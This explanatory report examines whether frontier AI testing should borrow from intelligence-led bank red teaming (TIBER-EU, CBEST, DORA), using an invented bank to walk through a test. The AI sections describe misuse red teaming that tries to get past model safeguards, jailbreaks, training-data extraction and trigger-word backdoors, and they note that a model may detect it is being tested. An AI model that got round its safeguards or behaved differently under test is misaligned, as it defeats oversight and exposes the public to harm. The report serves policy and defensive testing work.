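# Intelligence-Led Red Teaming for Frontier AI: What Independent Model Testing Can Take from TIBER

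## What is intelligence-led red teaming, and which kinds of AI testing could borrow from it?

Intelligence-led red teaming is a controlled attack on an organisation, using the methods of attackers who threaten it or who analysts think are likely to. The organisation pays for the attack but keeps it secret from the staff who would have to stop it, and only a handful of managers know about it. Central banks have developed the practice since 2014 for banks, payment systems and other financial firms. The main rulebook in the European Union is TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), which the European Central Bank (ECB) published in 2018 and revised in January 2025.

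AI developers also use the term "red teaming", but mostly to mean trying to make a chatbot misbehave by typing prompts, which is narrower than what security testers mean by it. Some researchers think that tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, would be stronger if they borrowed more from the security industry. Because "red teaming" covers very different tests, we need to distinguish them before judging that idea.

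*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours in their Cold War exercises, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified systems.

### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

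A vulnerability scan automatically checks machines against a catalogue of known flaws, such as missing updates and weak settings. It can show that a flaw is probably there, but not whether an attacker could make use of it. In a penetration test, a person finds this out for a particular system by trying to exploit its flaws. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), penetration tests give a detailed and useful picture of technical weaknesses, but often of a single system in isolation, and they do not cover the full course of a targeted attack on a whole institution.

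A red team test follows that full course. The testers work towards an objective, such as altering a payment record, by any route the imitated attacker would plausibly take. They might forge an email, visit the building, or spend weeks moving quietly from one machine to the next. Because the defenders have no warning, the test also provides evidence of whether anyone notices the intruder and how they respond, which a penetration test of one system does not.

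Suppose a bank has an out-of-date server. A scan finds the old version number. A penetration tester breaks into the server and copies a file. A red team may never touch the server, because it can get a password by phoning the help desk, and the bank then learns that nobody noticed the intrusion for a month.

The red team test does not replace the cheaper tests, because it follows a few routes in depth and can miss flaws that a scan would find in an afternoon. It is also expensive, so the ECB treats one test every three years as the norm. *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, combines tests at least yearly for critical systems and services with a threat-led test every three years for firms that count as critical.

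The term "penetration testing" can be misleading. The Bank of England uses it for the attack stage of its own scheme, and EU law uses "threat-led penetration testing" for the entire exercise. Both mean a red team test.

### From CBEST to DORA

The British scheme, CBEST, came before the European one. The Bank of England (2014) launched it on 10 June 2014, after its Financial Policy Committee had recommended testing how well the financial sector would withstand cyber-attack. Analysts use intelligence from government and accredited companies to work out who might attack a particular institution, and testers then replicate those attackers' techniques. The Bank thought CBEST differed from the tests that financial firms already bought because it used real threat intelligence and focused on the more sophisticated and persistent attacks on critical systems. The Bank also helped write the first accreditation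 standards for commercial intelligence firms.

CBEST began as a voluntary scheme, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *New cyber attack testing framework outlined for UK banks*, but it has since become stricter. Under the current guide, the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators lead the assessment and agree among themselves which firms to ask for one, though a firm can also volunteer. The average project takes nine to twelve months.

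The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), heard about CBEST in an international working group and asked the Bank of England for advice. According to *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*, by two DNB officials (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019), DNB decided to develop TIBER in February 2016 and ran the pilot round in 2017. It kept the British test largely intact but changed the role of the authorities. In Britain, supervisors drove the programme and wanted firms to comply, while DNB acted as a convener. DNB worried that no bank would agree to a daring test if the findings could bring immediate supervisory measures. It therefore placed the TIBER team in its central-banking arm, away from the supervisors, made participation voluntary, and went through a pilot test itself. Supervisors received a summary and the repair plan, and could see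 more detail only at the tested bank's premises.

By 2018 several countries had such schemes or wanted them, and a bank active in many of them might have to take a separate test in each. The ECB and the EU's national central banks wrote TIBER-EU, basing it largely on the Dutch scheme, so that authorities could recognise one another's tests. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* lists twenty countries that have adopted it. Authorities that adopted it could make testing voluntary for firms.

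The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation of 2022, made threat-led penetration tests compulsory for some financial firms. Under its Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes* (2022), firms that authorities select must undergo a test at least every three years, though an authority can ask for more or less frequent tests. The European Union's (2025) technical standards for these tests mirror TIBER-EU's method, process and structure. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) describes what the January revision of TIBER-EU in turn took from the law: strict deadlines, some new names for the teams, and compulsory "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work through the attack together. In November 2025 the ECB issued a guide for using TIBER-EU in the compulsory tests of the eurozone's significant banks, according to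 A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

### What an AI red team attacks

In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models in a competition that the White House co-hosted at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants typed prompts to try to make a model do things like confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a (fake) credit card number. CSET's analysts doubted that the term "red teaming" fitted, because a cyber red team breaks into something the way a real attacker would, while clever prompting is closer to a stress test of software.

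The term still has no settled meaning. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that significant questions remained open about what AI red teaming means and how it relates to the older practice. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines it in *AI Red Teaming* as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems", which is broad enough to cover nearly any test by an outsider.

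It helps to ask what exactly is under attack.

Sometimes the target is the model's capability. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. "Attack" is a loose term for this, because the testers are measuring what the model can do, and they generally want its refusals out of the way so that they don't hide the result.

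Misuse red teaming tests the safeguards: the model's trained refusals, input and output filters, account monitoring, bans, and human review. The testers pose as a customer who wants harmful help and try to get it despite these safeguards. DEF CON was a simple version in which testers used only prompts. The results need to be interpreted alongside the capability evaluation, because an attacker gains very little by getting past the safeguards of a model that cannot do the harmful thing.

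The remaining target is the developer's own network, where an intruder might steal the model or tamper with it. CSET noted that Google's red team already rehearsed attempts to copy a model, as well as "backdoor" attacks that make a model behave as the attacker chooses when a trigger word appears. A thief who copies a model can run it without the safeguards its developer placed around it.

A simulated attack on the developer's network is by far the most similar to a bank test. Like a bank, an AI company has staff, offices, suppliers and something worth stealing, and the ECB calls TIBER-EU "entity-agnostic and sector-agnostic". Using the framework for this would require a willing authority and some new scenarios, but little new theory. This report mainly covers capability evaluations and misuse red teaming, which are harder cases because it is unclear how much of the bank test would apply to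 them.

### Should AI testers join the security trade?

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, make the fullest case for borrowing in their September position paper, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and that the two should merge. Their evidence is a literature review, by largely the same team, of 69 papers on cyber red teaming and 99 on AI red teaming, sorted by the stages of an engagement that each paper covered.

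The two literatures barely overlap. All 99 AI papers describe a red team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers do. The cyber papers cover the stages more fully. No AI paper reports a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and host agree on goals, likely attackers and rules. Nor does any report scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities, or exploiting a flaw in the ordinary software around the model.

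These counts cover only publications, so they probably exaggerate the gap in practice. An academic who finds a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules) has no client to agree terms with, so the missing stage may be more common in academic papers than in professional testing. Company teams can also test more broadly. Microsoft says its AI red team found a flaw in a video-processing application that let an attacker gain higher privileges on the system, a familiar kind of weakness in ordinary software.

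The missing pre-engagement stage still matters, because that is when a cyber red team decides whom to imitate. Sinha and colleagues repeat a related complaint that jailbreak researchers don't specify the attacker, compete over small gains in success rate, and don't check whether a web search would have produced the same harmful text. Their remedy is close to what CBEST's analysts do. They say AI red teams should write profiles of likely attackers from threat intelligence and usage records, keep the profiles current, and focus on flaws that are both high-risk and likely to be exploited.

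They also find accountability lacking. In one of their examples, researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same one. The Dutch banks had a way to share such findings. DNB held small confidential meetings where experts who had been through a test told one another what had gone wrong, in person and never in writing.

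Some people think the merger is a mistake because AI systems differ in kind from software. They argue that AI needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own reward schemes for those who find them, and that the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as software, even if the systems themselves differ. An attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the model or the login page. Parts that are safe alone can fail in combination, and a system can be sound despite an unsound part if the controls around it are good. CISA similarly argues that software testers have four decades of experience and that AI evaluators should avoid "reinventing the wheel".

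This answer seems right for misuse red teaming. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use a clever prompt, a stolen account or a stolen model, whichever is easiest, and a test confined to prompts misses the last two. The answer is less convincing for capability evaluations, because no attacker is choosing a way in. Evaluators, often chemists or virologists, measure what the model can do, and skill at breaking into systems is of limited help with that.

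The paper acknowledges several differences between AI testing and traditional cyber red teaming. AI models fail in ways that nobody predicted and for reasons that are hard to trace, and some of their flaws have no known fix. Traditional cyber red teaming also deals mainly with harm to the organisation under test, whereas a misused model harms outsiders. I would put more weight on that last difference than the paper does, because a bank that lets a thief in loses its own money, while much of the harm from a misused model falls on people who never dealt with its developer. That weakens the developer's motive to pay for a thorough test.

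Majumdar and colleagues raise a different objection, that the cyber model is itself too narrow. They argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, and that testers who arrive once the system exists are too late to ask whether it was a good idea.

### What there is to borrow

Much of TIBER-EU is procedure for banks and their supervisors. Three of its structural features have no necessary tie to banking.

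One team studies the likely attackers and a different team carries out the attack, while a small group inside the institution manages the test and a public authority oversees it. According to Hielkema and Kleijmeer, intelligence is kept apart from attack because testers who choose their own scenarios may favour, knowingly or not, approaches they have used before. In the early Dutch tests, one company could supply both teams, provided they were separate.

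Threat intelligence sets the scope of the test. At CBEST's launch, Andrew Gracie of the Bank of England said the tests should use the attacks that, on current intelligence, posed the greatest danger to financial stability, given both their probability and impact. Without this guidance, the testers' tools tend to determine what they test. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* gives the example of a red team at a bank. If the team brings lockpicks, it can test the doors, but the lockpicks look suspicious to employees and make it harder for the team to talk its way past them.

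In intelligence-led red teaming, the defenders do not know that a test is under way. The main argument for this in DNB's *Threat Intelligence Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER)* is that real attackers give no notice, which is a good argument for a bank. At an AI developer, it is less obvious who the defenders are. Some are staff who review suspicious accounts, and the test can be kept secret from them much as it can from a bank's staff. Others are automatic filters, which are unaffected by a warning. The model's own refusals are also a defence, and a model may detect that it is being tested without being told.

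## How does a TIBER test work?

Aldermark is an invented bank that lends to small businesses and runs an instant-payment service. It is large enough for the ECB to supervise it directly as a "significant institution". One March, the ECB writes to a manager in Aldermark's information security department to say that the bank must undergo a threat-led penetration test, and to name the official who will follow the test. The manager's colleagues don't know about it.

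DORA's technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), is binding and fixes the steps and deadlines of a test and the contents of each document. The January 2025 version of TIBER-EU covers the same steps in more detail but is not law. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for banks like Aldermark, describes the law as the "what" of a test and TIBER-EU as the "how", and the law takes precedence where they differ. A bank that volunteers for a TIBER test has no legal duty to follow the framework, but other authorities will only recognise the test if it meets the framework's mandatory requirements. A voluntary test doesn't count towards a significant bank's compulsory ones.

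### Who knows, and who decides

Aldermark's board is accountable for the test. It appoints a control team lead, who recruits the rest of the control team. These are the few people inside the bank who know about the test and manage it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping this team as small as possible while including people who know the bank's systems and people senior enough to make risky decisions. Aldermark's lead chooses a payments specialist, an IT architect, a project manager and the chief operating officer. A contractor runs some of the bank's servers, so one of the contractor's managers joins too.

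The control team hires the outside firms, proposes the scope, chooses the scenarios, and decides when the attackers need help. It can halt the attack if something is about to break. It knows everything about the test and is responsible for any damage the test causes.

Everyone else at the bank and its suppliers who helps defend the bank belongs to the blue team, including the analysts who watch the network for intruders, the help desk, and the contractor's technicians. They don't know about the test until the attack is over, so they respond to anything suspicious as they would on any other day.

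The threat intelligence provider is an outside firm that studies who might attack Aldermark and how. It knows the scope and receives some inside information. It recommends scenarios, but the control team lead chooses which to use. The red team testers, who know the scope and the intelligence, carry out the attack. They can pick their own route within a plan that the control team and the authority have approved.

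The test manager is an official of the authority and has at least one deputy. The manager approves the main documents, checks who sits on the control team, and can speak directly to both outside firms. But the manager doesn't run the test and, according to the ECB, isn't accountable for its outcome or for the repairs that follow. If the manager and the control team lead can't agree on something important, each can take it to a superior. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise a bank during its test, though an authority short of staff may allow it.

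The test manager can also invalidate the test. The ECB's list of likely grounds includes an outside firm not doing its job, foul play by anyone involved, gross negligence, and a loss of quality, safety or secrecy. The manager must warn the control team lead as soon as invalidation looks possible, so that the bank can try to fix the problem. After an invalidation, Aldermark could continue the attack for its own benefit, but it would not receive the attestation, the document confirming that a proper test took place. In a compulsory test of a significant bank, the ECB can also end the test and order the bank to repeat it.

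### The bank hires its own attackers

Aldermark, not the central bank, chooses, contracts and pays both outside firms. The test manager checks the choice, and Aldermark is not allowed to sign a contract with a firm that the authority thinks falls short of the legal requirements.

Those requirements are mostly about experience. Under the European Commission's standard, the intelligence firm must assign a manager with at least five years in threat intelligence and a colleague with at least two, and supply three references. The testers need a manager with five years of penetration testing and red teaming, two more people with two years each, and five references. Both firms carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. As in the early Dutch tests, one company can provide both services if it uses separate staff, but nobody may attack the bank while also helping to defend it. If a bank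 can't find firms that qualify, it may hire others if it acts to reduce the added risk and records what it did.

A bank that picks its own attackers has a reason to prefer ones who will go easy on it. The rules only partly address this. A test manager can easily reject a firm without enough experience, but a firm with good references and little ambition is harder to spot until the attack has begun. After that, the manager's main safeguard is the weekly progress meeting.

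The intelligence provider must always come from outside the bank. The ECB strongly encourages banks to use outside testers too, and allows internal testers only in exceptional circumstances and with the test manager's approval. Internal testers already know what the bank's monitoring can detect, which a real intruder would have to find out, and they may be too used to the systems to notice their oddities. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all employed by the bank or its group's IT company for the past year. None of them can belong to the team that handles incidents. Under DORA, a bank that uses internal testers must still hire outside testers for every third test, and the European Commission counts a mixed team as internal. Significant banks, such as Aldermark, can't use internal testers at all.

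### Choosing what to attack

Aldermark has three months from the letter to submit a project plan, contact details, secure channels for messages, and a code name. It has six months to submit a scope document, which the board must approve first.

The scope starts from the bank's "critical or important functions", such as taking payments. These are the activities whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, interrupt its services, or put it in breach of its licence or of financial law. Aldermark must list all such functions and justify each one it leaves out of the test. As a rule of thumb, the ECB considers a maximum of ten per bank adequate. The binding rules set no such number, and DORA itself requires a test to cover several or all of these functions.

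Besides a function's importance to the bank, the European Commission tells banks to consider how much its failure would affect the wider financial system, whether another firm could easily take over the work, and whether threat intelligence points to it. A function's symbolic or political status can also matter. Aldermark finds fourteen critical functions and puts six in scope, including instant payments, business lending and the storage of customer records.

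For each function, the control team lists the computer systems that support it and sets at least one flag for each system. A flag is a concrete objective for the testers. It concerns the confidentiality of data (whether they can read it), its integrity (whether they can change it), or the availability of a service (whether they can stop it). Aldermark's flag for the customer database is to copy a marked file, and its flag for the payment system is to change the amount in a record prepared for the test.

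Availability is harder to test because the testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function. The flag for the instant-payment service is therefore to gain the administrator rights that would let an intruder switch it off. The control team then has to judge whether an intruder with those rights could really have switched off the service.

The flags limit the testers' targets, but the testers may reach them through any part of the bank's IT infrastructure. For example, a neglected meeting-room booking system could be the first step towards the payment records. If a supplier runs the relevant system, the bank may need a contract that permits testing there, and the ECB recommends including such clauses in future contracts.

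The attack takes place on live systems that customers are using, so a mistake could crash a service or expose real data. Before the attack begins, the control team checks that backups work, assesses the risks to the bank and to the financial system, and consults the test manager, who can send the assessment back if it seems insufficient. The contracts prohibit uncontrolled changes to data, destruction of equipment and disclosure of results. The ECB's list of prohibited acts also includes blackmail and threatening or bribing employees, so the test leaves out some methods that real criminals use.

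### From intelligence to scenarios

The intelligence firm may be able to start from a general report on threats to the country's financial sector, covering which groups attack which kinds of institution and how. The ECB recommends that each country produce one, but it is optional. Without it, each intelligence firm has to do this research itself. The authority or the industry can commission the report, and the national intelligence agency may review it.

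Each test must have its own targeted threat intelligence report. To produce it, the firm researches which attackers have a motive to go after a bank like Aldermark, what they can do, and how they usually work. It also examines the bank as an attacker would see it from outside, looking for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, software with known flaws, revealing posts by employees, and data for sale on criminal markets. It may also study how to get into the building.

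The bank helps the provider by giving it an overview of each system in scope, the bank's own threat assessment, and examples of recent attacks. This help compensates for the provider having only a few weeks and having to obey the law, while real attackers can spend months preparing and break the law. The ECB requires that a capable attacker could have obtained the same information with more time and fewer ethical constraints.

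The firm then presents a long list of possible scenarios, each describing an attack from start to finish. The scenarios must involve different attackers and methods, and together must target every function in scope. The testers comment on what is feasible and the test manager gives an opinion. The control team lead selects at least three, which must include one that threatens availability, one integrity and one confidentiality.

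In Aldermark's first scenario, a ransomware gang gets in through a supplier and moves towards the instant-payment service. In the second, thieves who specialise in banks try to alter payments. In the third, a state-backed group seeks the records of certain business customers.

These three scenarios are based on evidence about real attackers. The bank may also choose one scenario per test that isn't, which the ECB calls scenario-X. It can use methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet, or cover something else that matters to the bank but isn't based on a known threat. Aldermark adds an attack through a small software firm's automatic updates, a route that none of the groups in its report has used against a bank. If the bank hasn't chosen a scenario-X at this stage, it can still convert one of its other scenarios during the attack, provided that the control team, the testers and the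 test manager agree.

The limit keeps the test close to the evidence. Without it, testers could spend the whole period on clever attacks that no criminal would bother with. But it also means that most of any test is based on attackers whom somebody has already observed. The framework loosens this a little, as the ECB tells testers to combine the methods of several relevant groups rather than simply copy past attacks.

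### The attack, and help for the attackers

The testers turn the scenarios into a plan that describes each expected route and its flags, the schedule, the methods they may and may not use, and the ethical limits on deceiving staff. The schedule has to show three stages for each scenario: getting into the bank's systems, moving through them, and reaching the objective and getting out. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the testers should also explain why their team suits the job. If most of the bank's systems run on mainframes, for instance, someone on the team should know mainframes. The control team and the test manager both approve the plan.

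The attack must then last at least twelve weeks. The testers log everything they do and report at least weekly to the control team and the test manager. They don't have to follow the plan step by step. If one route is blocked, they should look for another, as a real attacker would, but they need approval to change the plan itself.

Aldermark's testers start with the ransomware scenario. They send forged emails to employees of the supplier, and for four weeks nobody falls for them. A real gang could keep trying for a year, or move on to another bank. The testers can do neither, and if they spend all twelve weeks trying to get in, Aldermark won't learn what happens once somebody does.

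The control team therefore gives the testers a leg-up, which is agreed help when they can't advance on their own in the time available. It may be information, such as a network diagram, or access, such as a laptop with an ordinary employee's account. The plan already lists the likely leg-ups and the date by which the testers will need each one. Both the control team and the test manager must approve each leg-up, and the testers must record it in their report. The control team has to prepare leg-ups quietly, because an unexplained new account might set off an alarm.

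In TIBER-EU, the ECB tells banks not to help testers by giving them direct access to a flag or disabling security controls. If Aldermark handed over the payment record, the testers would reach the flag without showing that anyone else could. If it switched off its monitoring, the blue team would have no chance to catch them. The binding standard defines leg-ups and requires approval for them, but it doesn't list what a bank must refuse.

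A leg-up changes what the result means, and anyone who reads only the list of captured flags would miss this. If Aldermark's testers start from the laptop and reach the payment system nine days later, the bank learns that an intruder with one employee's account could do the same, but not that an intruder could get such an account. The four weeks of failed emails are weak evidence that getting one would be difficult.

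The testers may also find a flaw too dangerous to leave open, such as one that would let any criminal into the payment system. The control team can then have it repaired before the test ends, while revealing as little as possible about how it was found.

### Keeping the secret

Tests are kept secret because, according to the European Commission, staff who know about one will probably be more alert than usual, which would alter the result. Only the control team, the board, the two outside firms and the authority may know about the test, and only as much as they need to. They use the code name, "Larch" in Aldermark's case, in documents and messages so that a stray email doesn't reveal which bank is under attack.

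The control team members must keep doing their normal jobs alongside colleagues they are deceiving. The ECB acknowledges that this can be difficult to do without raising suspicion, and recommends that members sign a confidentiality agreement, partly for their own protection.

At most banks, an analyst who notices something alerts a shift leader, who alerts an incident manager. Serious cases go to executives, who may call the police. The control team must also have access to the top of this chain, so that somebody who knows about the test hears of any alarm it causes before the bank contacts anyone outside. At Aldermark, that person is the chief operating officer.

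Under this arrangement, the test provides good evidence about how analysts and incident managers respond when they believe an attack is real, but much less about how top executives would respond, since at least one of them knows it is a test.

In the seventh week, an analyst at Aldermark notices that a payroll server has logged in to a machine it has never contacted. She cuts the server off from the network and raises the alarm. The control team does nothing at first, because the test is partly meant to measure her response. The ECB advises a control team to stop an escalation only if it would harm the business or draw in outsiders who shouldn't be involved.

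By the evening the incident manager wants to shut down the payment servers and report the attack to the police. The lead now pauses the test, and the chief operating officer calls off the shutdown while revealing as little as possible. The bank then has to propose a way to continue the test in secret, which the test manager must approve.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes several options. The control team can use a cover story, for example that the analyst has come across a routine penetration test of one system, or tell the testers to wait until the defenders relax. The ECB warns that testers often pause and then return with the same method that gave them away. Aldermark uses the cover story, waits ten days, and sends the testers in by a different route.

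If nothing of this sort would work, the test can continue as a limited joint exercise, in which attackers and defenders cooperate on part of the attack. This is a last resort and needs the test manager's approval. In one form, "catch-and-release", the defenders learn that a test is under way, but not necessarily what kind or what its scenarios are. They report anything they detect to the testers over an agreed channel. If the testers caused it, the defenders unblock the machine or account and the attack continues. In another form, a "war game", the defenders also know which flags the testers are after and try to stop the testers from reaching them.

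Time spent this way counts towards the twelve-week minimum, so a valid test may include weeks in which the defenders knew about it. The test summary must mention this, but it is not on the list of what an attestation must contain.

A real attack might also happen during the test. The control team may then have to reveal the test so that the defenders can tell the testers from the real attackers, and postpone the rest of the test.

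The blue team has done its job if the analyst catches the testers. But if a member of the control team tells her about the test, it no longer shows how the bank copes with an unexpected attack, and the authority may withhold the attestation.

### After the attack

The control team, the testers, the intelligence firm and the test manager agree on when the attack is over. The control team lead then tells the blue team that it was a test, and the analyst learns that the intruders in the payroll server were the testers.

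The testers have four weeks to write their report. It covers the flags they reached and missed, the routes that worked and those that didn't, any leg-ups, and the underlying cause of each success. The blue team uses this report to write its own, which lists its actions alongside the testers' and is due within ten weeks of the end of the attack.

The comparison matters because a missed attack can have several explanations. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that defenders search all their logs for attack steps that their systems recorded but nobody detected. The system may not have been connected to the bank's monitoring, the monitoring may have had no rule for that behaviour, or somebody may have dismissed an alarm. Each explanation requires a different repair, and the testers can't tell from their side which one applies.

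Within the same ten weeks, the two teams meet to replay the attack step by step. The testers explain what they did and what else they could have done with more time. The teams then hold a joint exercise, the compulsory form of purple teaming, on questions that the attack left open. It can be a discussion, for instance about how Aldermark would restore its services if the ransomware gang had succeeded. The teams can also repeat part of the attack on the live systems while the defenders watch their screens, or try a variation that was too risky to attempt in secret. The testers therefore ideally leave their hidden access in place until the exercise is over, then remove it and delete the passwords they collected.

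All the participants also give one another feedback on how the test went, though the test manager doesn't have to.

Once the test manager confirms that both reports are complete, Aldermark has eight weeks to deliver a summary of the test and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix and its expected completion, the people responsible, and the risk of leaving the weakness unfixed.

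The authority then issues the attestation. It contains the dates, the functions in scope, any functions the testers did not get round to attacking, the length of the attack, whether internal testers took part, and the documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to include how many flags the testers captured. The attestation confirms that the test was genuine but doesn't assess the bank's security, so a bank that lost all its flags can receive the same attestation as one that lost none.

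That fits the ECB's position that the outcome is "not a pass or fail" but a way for the bank to learn. For a compulsory test, this describes the attestation better than the consequences, because the ECB also calls the test "an effective supervisory tool", and the team that supervises Aldermark will assess both the results and the remediation plan. DNB once feared that Dutch banks would refuse to be tested. Under DORA, Aldermark can't refuse, but it still has some influence over how daring the test is through its choice of testers, scope and scenarios.

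What the authority learns can also help other banks. The ECB tells each national team to look for weaknesses that recur across its tests and share them in a suitable form. The team may also pass anonymised lessons to a centre at the ECB that collects them for all of Europe.

### More than a year from start to finish

| Stage | Time | Status under DORA's technical standard |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months (about 26 weeks) | Binding deadline |
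| Threat intelligence | 4 to 6 weeks | Guidance only |
| Attack plan | 2 to 3 weeks | Guidance only |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Binding minimum |
| Closure | About 18 weeks | Binding deadlines of 10 and 8 weeks, with the test manager's review in between |

This adds up to roughly 62 to 65 weeks. A bank that starts looking for firms before the official letter arrives may need less time. A long attack or a slow review adds time, and the standard sets no deadline for the test manager to check the two reports. At the usual pace of one test every three years, Aldermark would be in some stage of a test about two-fifths of the time.

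Much of the work falls on a few people. The ECB's weekly estimates, which assume 24 weeks of preparation, add up to about 410 to 950 hours over the whole test for the control team lead and about 250 to 530 hours for each other member. The busiest stage is the attack, when the lead may need up to 30 hours a week.

Besides these deadlines, the binding rules cover most of the test's structure: secrecy, the outside intelligence firm, the minimum of three scenarios, the limit of one scenario not based on known threats, the replay, the joint exercise and the remediation plan. TIBER-EU adds much of the practical guidance, including the rule of thumb about ten functions, the advice on cover stories and the limits on leg-ups. Aldermark could depart from that guidance without breaking the law, but it would have to convince the test manager, who must approve the scope, the intelligence report and the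 attack plan, that the test would still be effective.

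## Does this kind of testing make banks harder to attack?

This kind of testing probably makes banks harder to attack, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. Testers regularly find ways into large, closely supervised banks, and a bank that knows about a way in can close it. The published evidence doesn't settle whether tested banks then suffer fewer or milder attacks from real criminals.

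### What testers found in Britain

British regulators publish a summary of CBEST results every year. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, last updated in January 2026, covers 13 tests. The tested firms included banks, insurers, asset managers, and companies that run financial infrastructure such as payment systems.

Most of the weaknesses were mundane. Testers found machines with missing updates or inconsistent settings, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets or shared folders. Some accounts had more access than their owners needed, and some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. At some firms, the systems where programmers develop software were barely separated from the ones that serve customers, which made a break-in more dangerous. Some firms had badly tuned alarms, and some didn't inspect their network traffic well enough to tell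 an intruder's messages from legitimate ones.

For the first time, the Bank also describes the methods that worked at each stage of an attack. The testers might begin by collecting employees' names and roles from public sources and using them to write a convincing email, or they might get in through a supplier. They hide malicious code inside a trusted program to keep their access after a restart or a password change. Next they look for an exposed password or impersonate a user with more privileges, and they move between machines with ordinary remote-access tools. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff, or a malicious insider.

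The Bank counts 469 successful tactics across the 13 tests, or about 36 per test. A single intrusion takes many steps, so these are not 469 separate break-ins. The Bank doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so no one can work out a success rate. It also doesn't publish how often defenders noticed the testers, how long this took, or how many of the weaknesses firms have since repaired.

The Bank mainly gives advice on repairs. It warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying problem in place, so similar weaknesses come back. For example, a firm might change one exposed password without asking why staff keep passwords in spreadsheets. The Bank wants firms to check that a repair has been made, works in practice and has reduced the risk.

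The same faults also turn up year after year. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as writing that their findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses".

This is weak evidence about whether the tests work. The regulators probably look at a largely different group of firms each year, so one year's repairs wouldn't show up in the next year's summary. Testers also look for an easy way in, and a large organisation nearly always has a password left exposed somewhere. Comparing the first and second tests of the same firm would be more informative, but the Bank's summary contains no such comparison.

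### Why the benefit is hard to measure

No published study appears to compare tested firms with untested ones. In an ideal study, researchers would take a group of similar banks, test half of them, and later see which half coped better with the same attack.

It also appears that no study has compared blind tests with announced ones. The case for secrecy therefore rests on the argument that staff who expect an attack will be more alert. That is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is or whether it justifies months of deception.

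One obstacle to such studies is that the tested banks were never a random sample. Hielkema and Kleijmeer report that some of the first Dutch participants had encouraged DNB to start the programme, and that some had already hired outside red teams. If these banks are hard to attack, it may be because they took security seriously before TIBER existed. Compulsory testing doesn't solve this, because authorities select the banks that matter most to the financial system, and these differ from the banks they leave out.

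Another obstacle is that major cyber-attacks on banks are rare. An official at a March 2026 seminar said that the financial sector had not yet experienced one, according to a summary by the think tank Eurofi, *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). Banks report other major incidents, but an official at the same seminar said that 38% of those come from changes to IT systems. A fall in total incidents could therefore mean only that banks had become more careful with software updates.

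The tests themselves also differ too much to compare. According to the review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), red teaming becomes a repeatable measurement when testers write a plan first, carry it out identically on each system, and score it against what the defences detected. TIBER testers instead work from scenarios written for one bank, change their route when something blocks them, and receive different leg-ups in different tests. This makes the attack more realistic, but a bank that loses two flags isn't necessarily more secure than one that loses four.

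Even a single bank would struggle to track its progress. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to hire a different testing company for each CBEST assessment, and says that regulators will look more closely at firms that don't. New testers bring new methods and may find weaknesses that the previous ones missed. But if a bank does better on its second test, it can't be sure whether its defences have improved or the new testers are less skilled.

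Confidentiality prevents outsiders from examining any of this, so researchers have no results to count. There is good reason for it, because a full test report is close to a set of instructions for breaking into a bank. Even DNB's supervisors don't get the results from its test team. In an interview with the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Rob Wassink DNB on cyber testing*, a DNB official explained that the tested institution passes them on afterwards.

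The lack of a pass mark has a similar effect. The ECB says a test should help a bank reach "a higher level of cyber maturity", but a TIBER test doesn't produce a score that would show whether it has. A score would probably make the tests worse, though, because it would give banks even more reason to choose gentle testers and easy flags.

Authorities could learn more without publishing any bank's results. By March 2026, about 80 banking groups had received notice that they must be tested, according to Eurofi. At one test every three years, that is about 27 tests a year, roughly twice the number in the latest British summary. Some banks will wait longer than others, so authorities could run the same short attack on a few banks that have had their test and a few that haven't. They could also publish the average time defenders took to notice the testers. Much of the data for this should already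 exist, because the blue team has to list its actions alongside those of the testers.

### What a test costs

The ECB's estimates of staff time add up to about 1,700 to 3,600 hours for Aldermark's control team of six, or one to two years of full-time work for one person. The bank also pays the fees of both outside firms, and its blue team spends further time chasing the testers, writing its report and taking part in the joint exercise.

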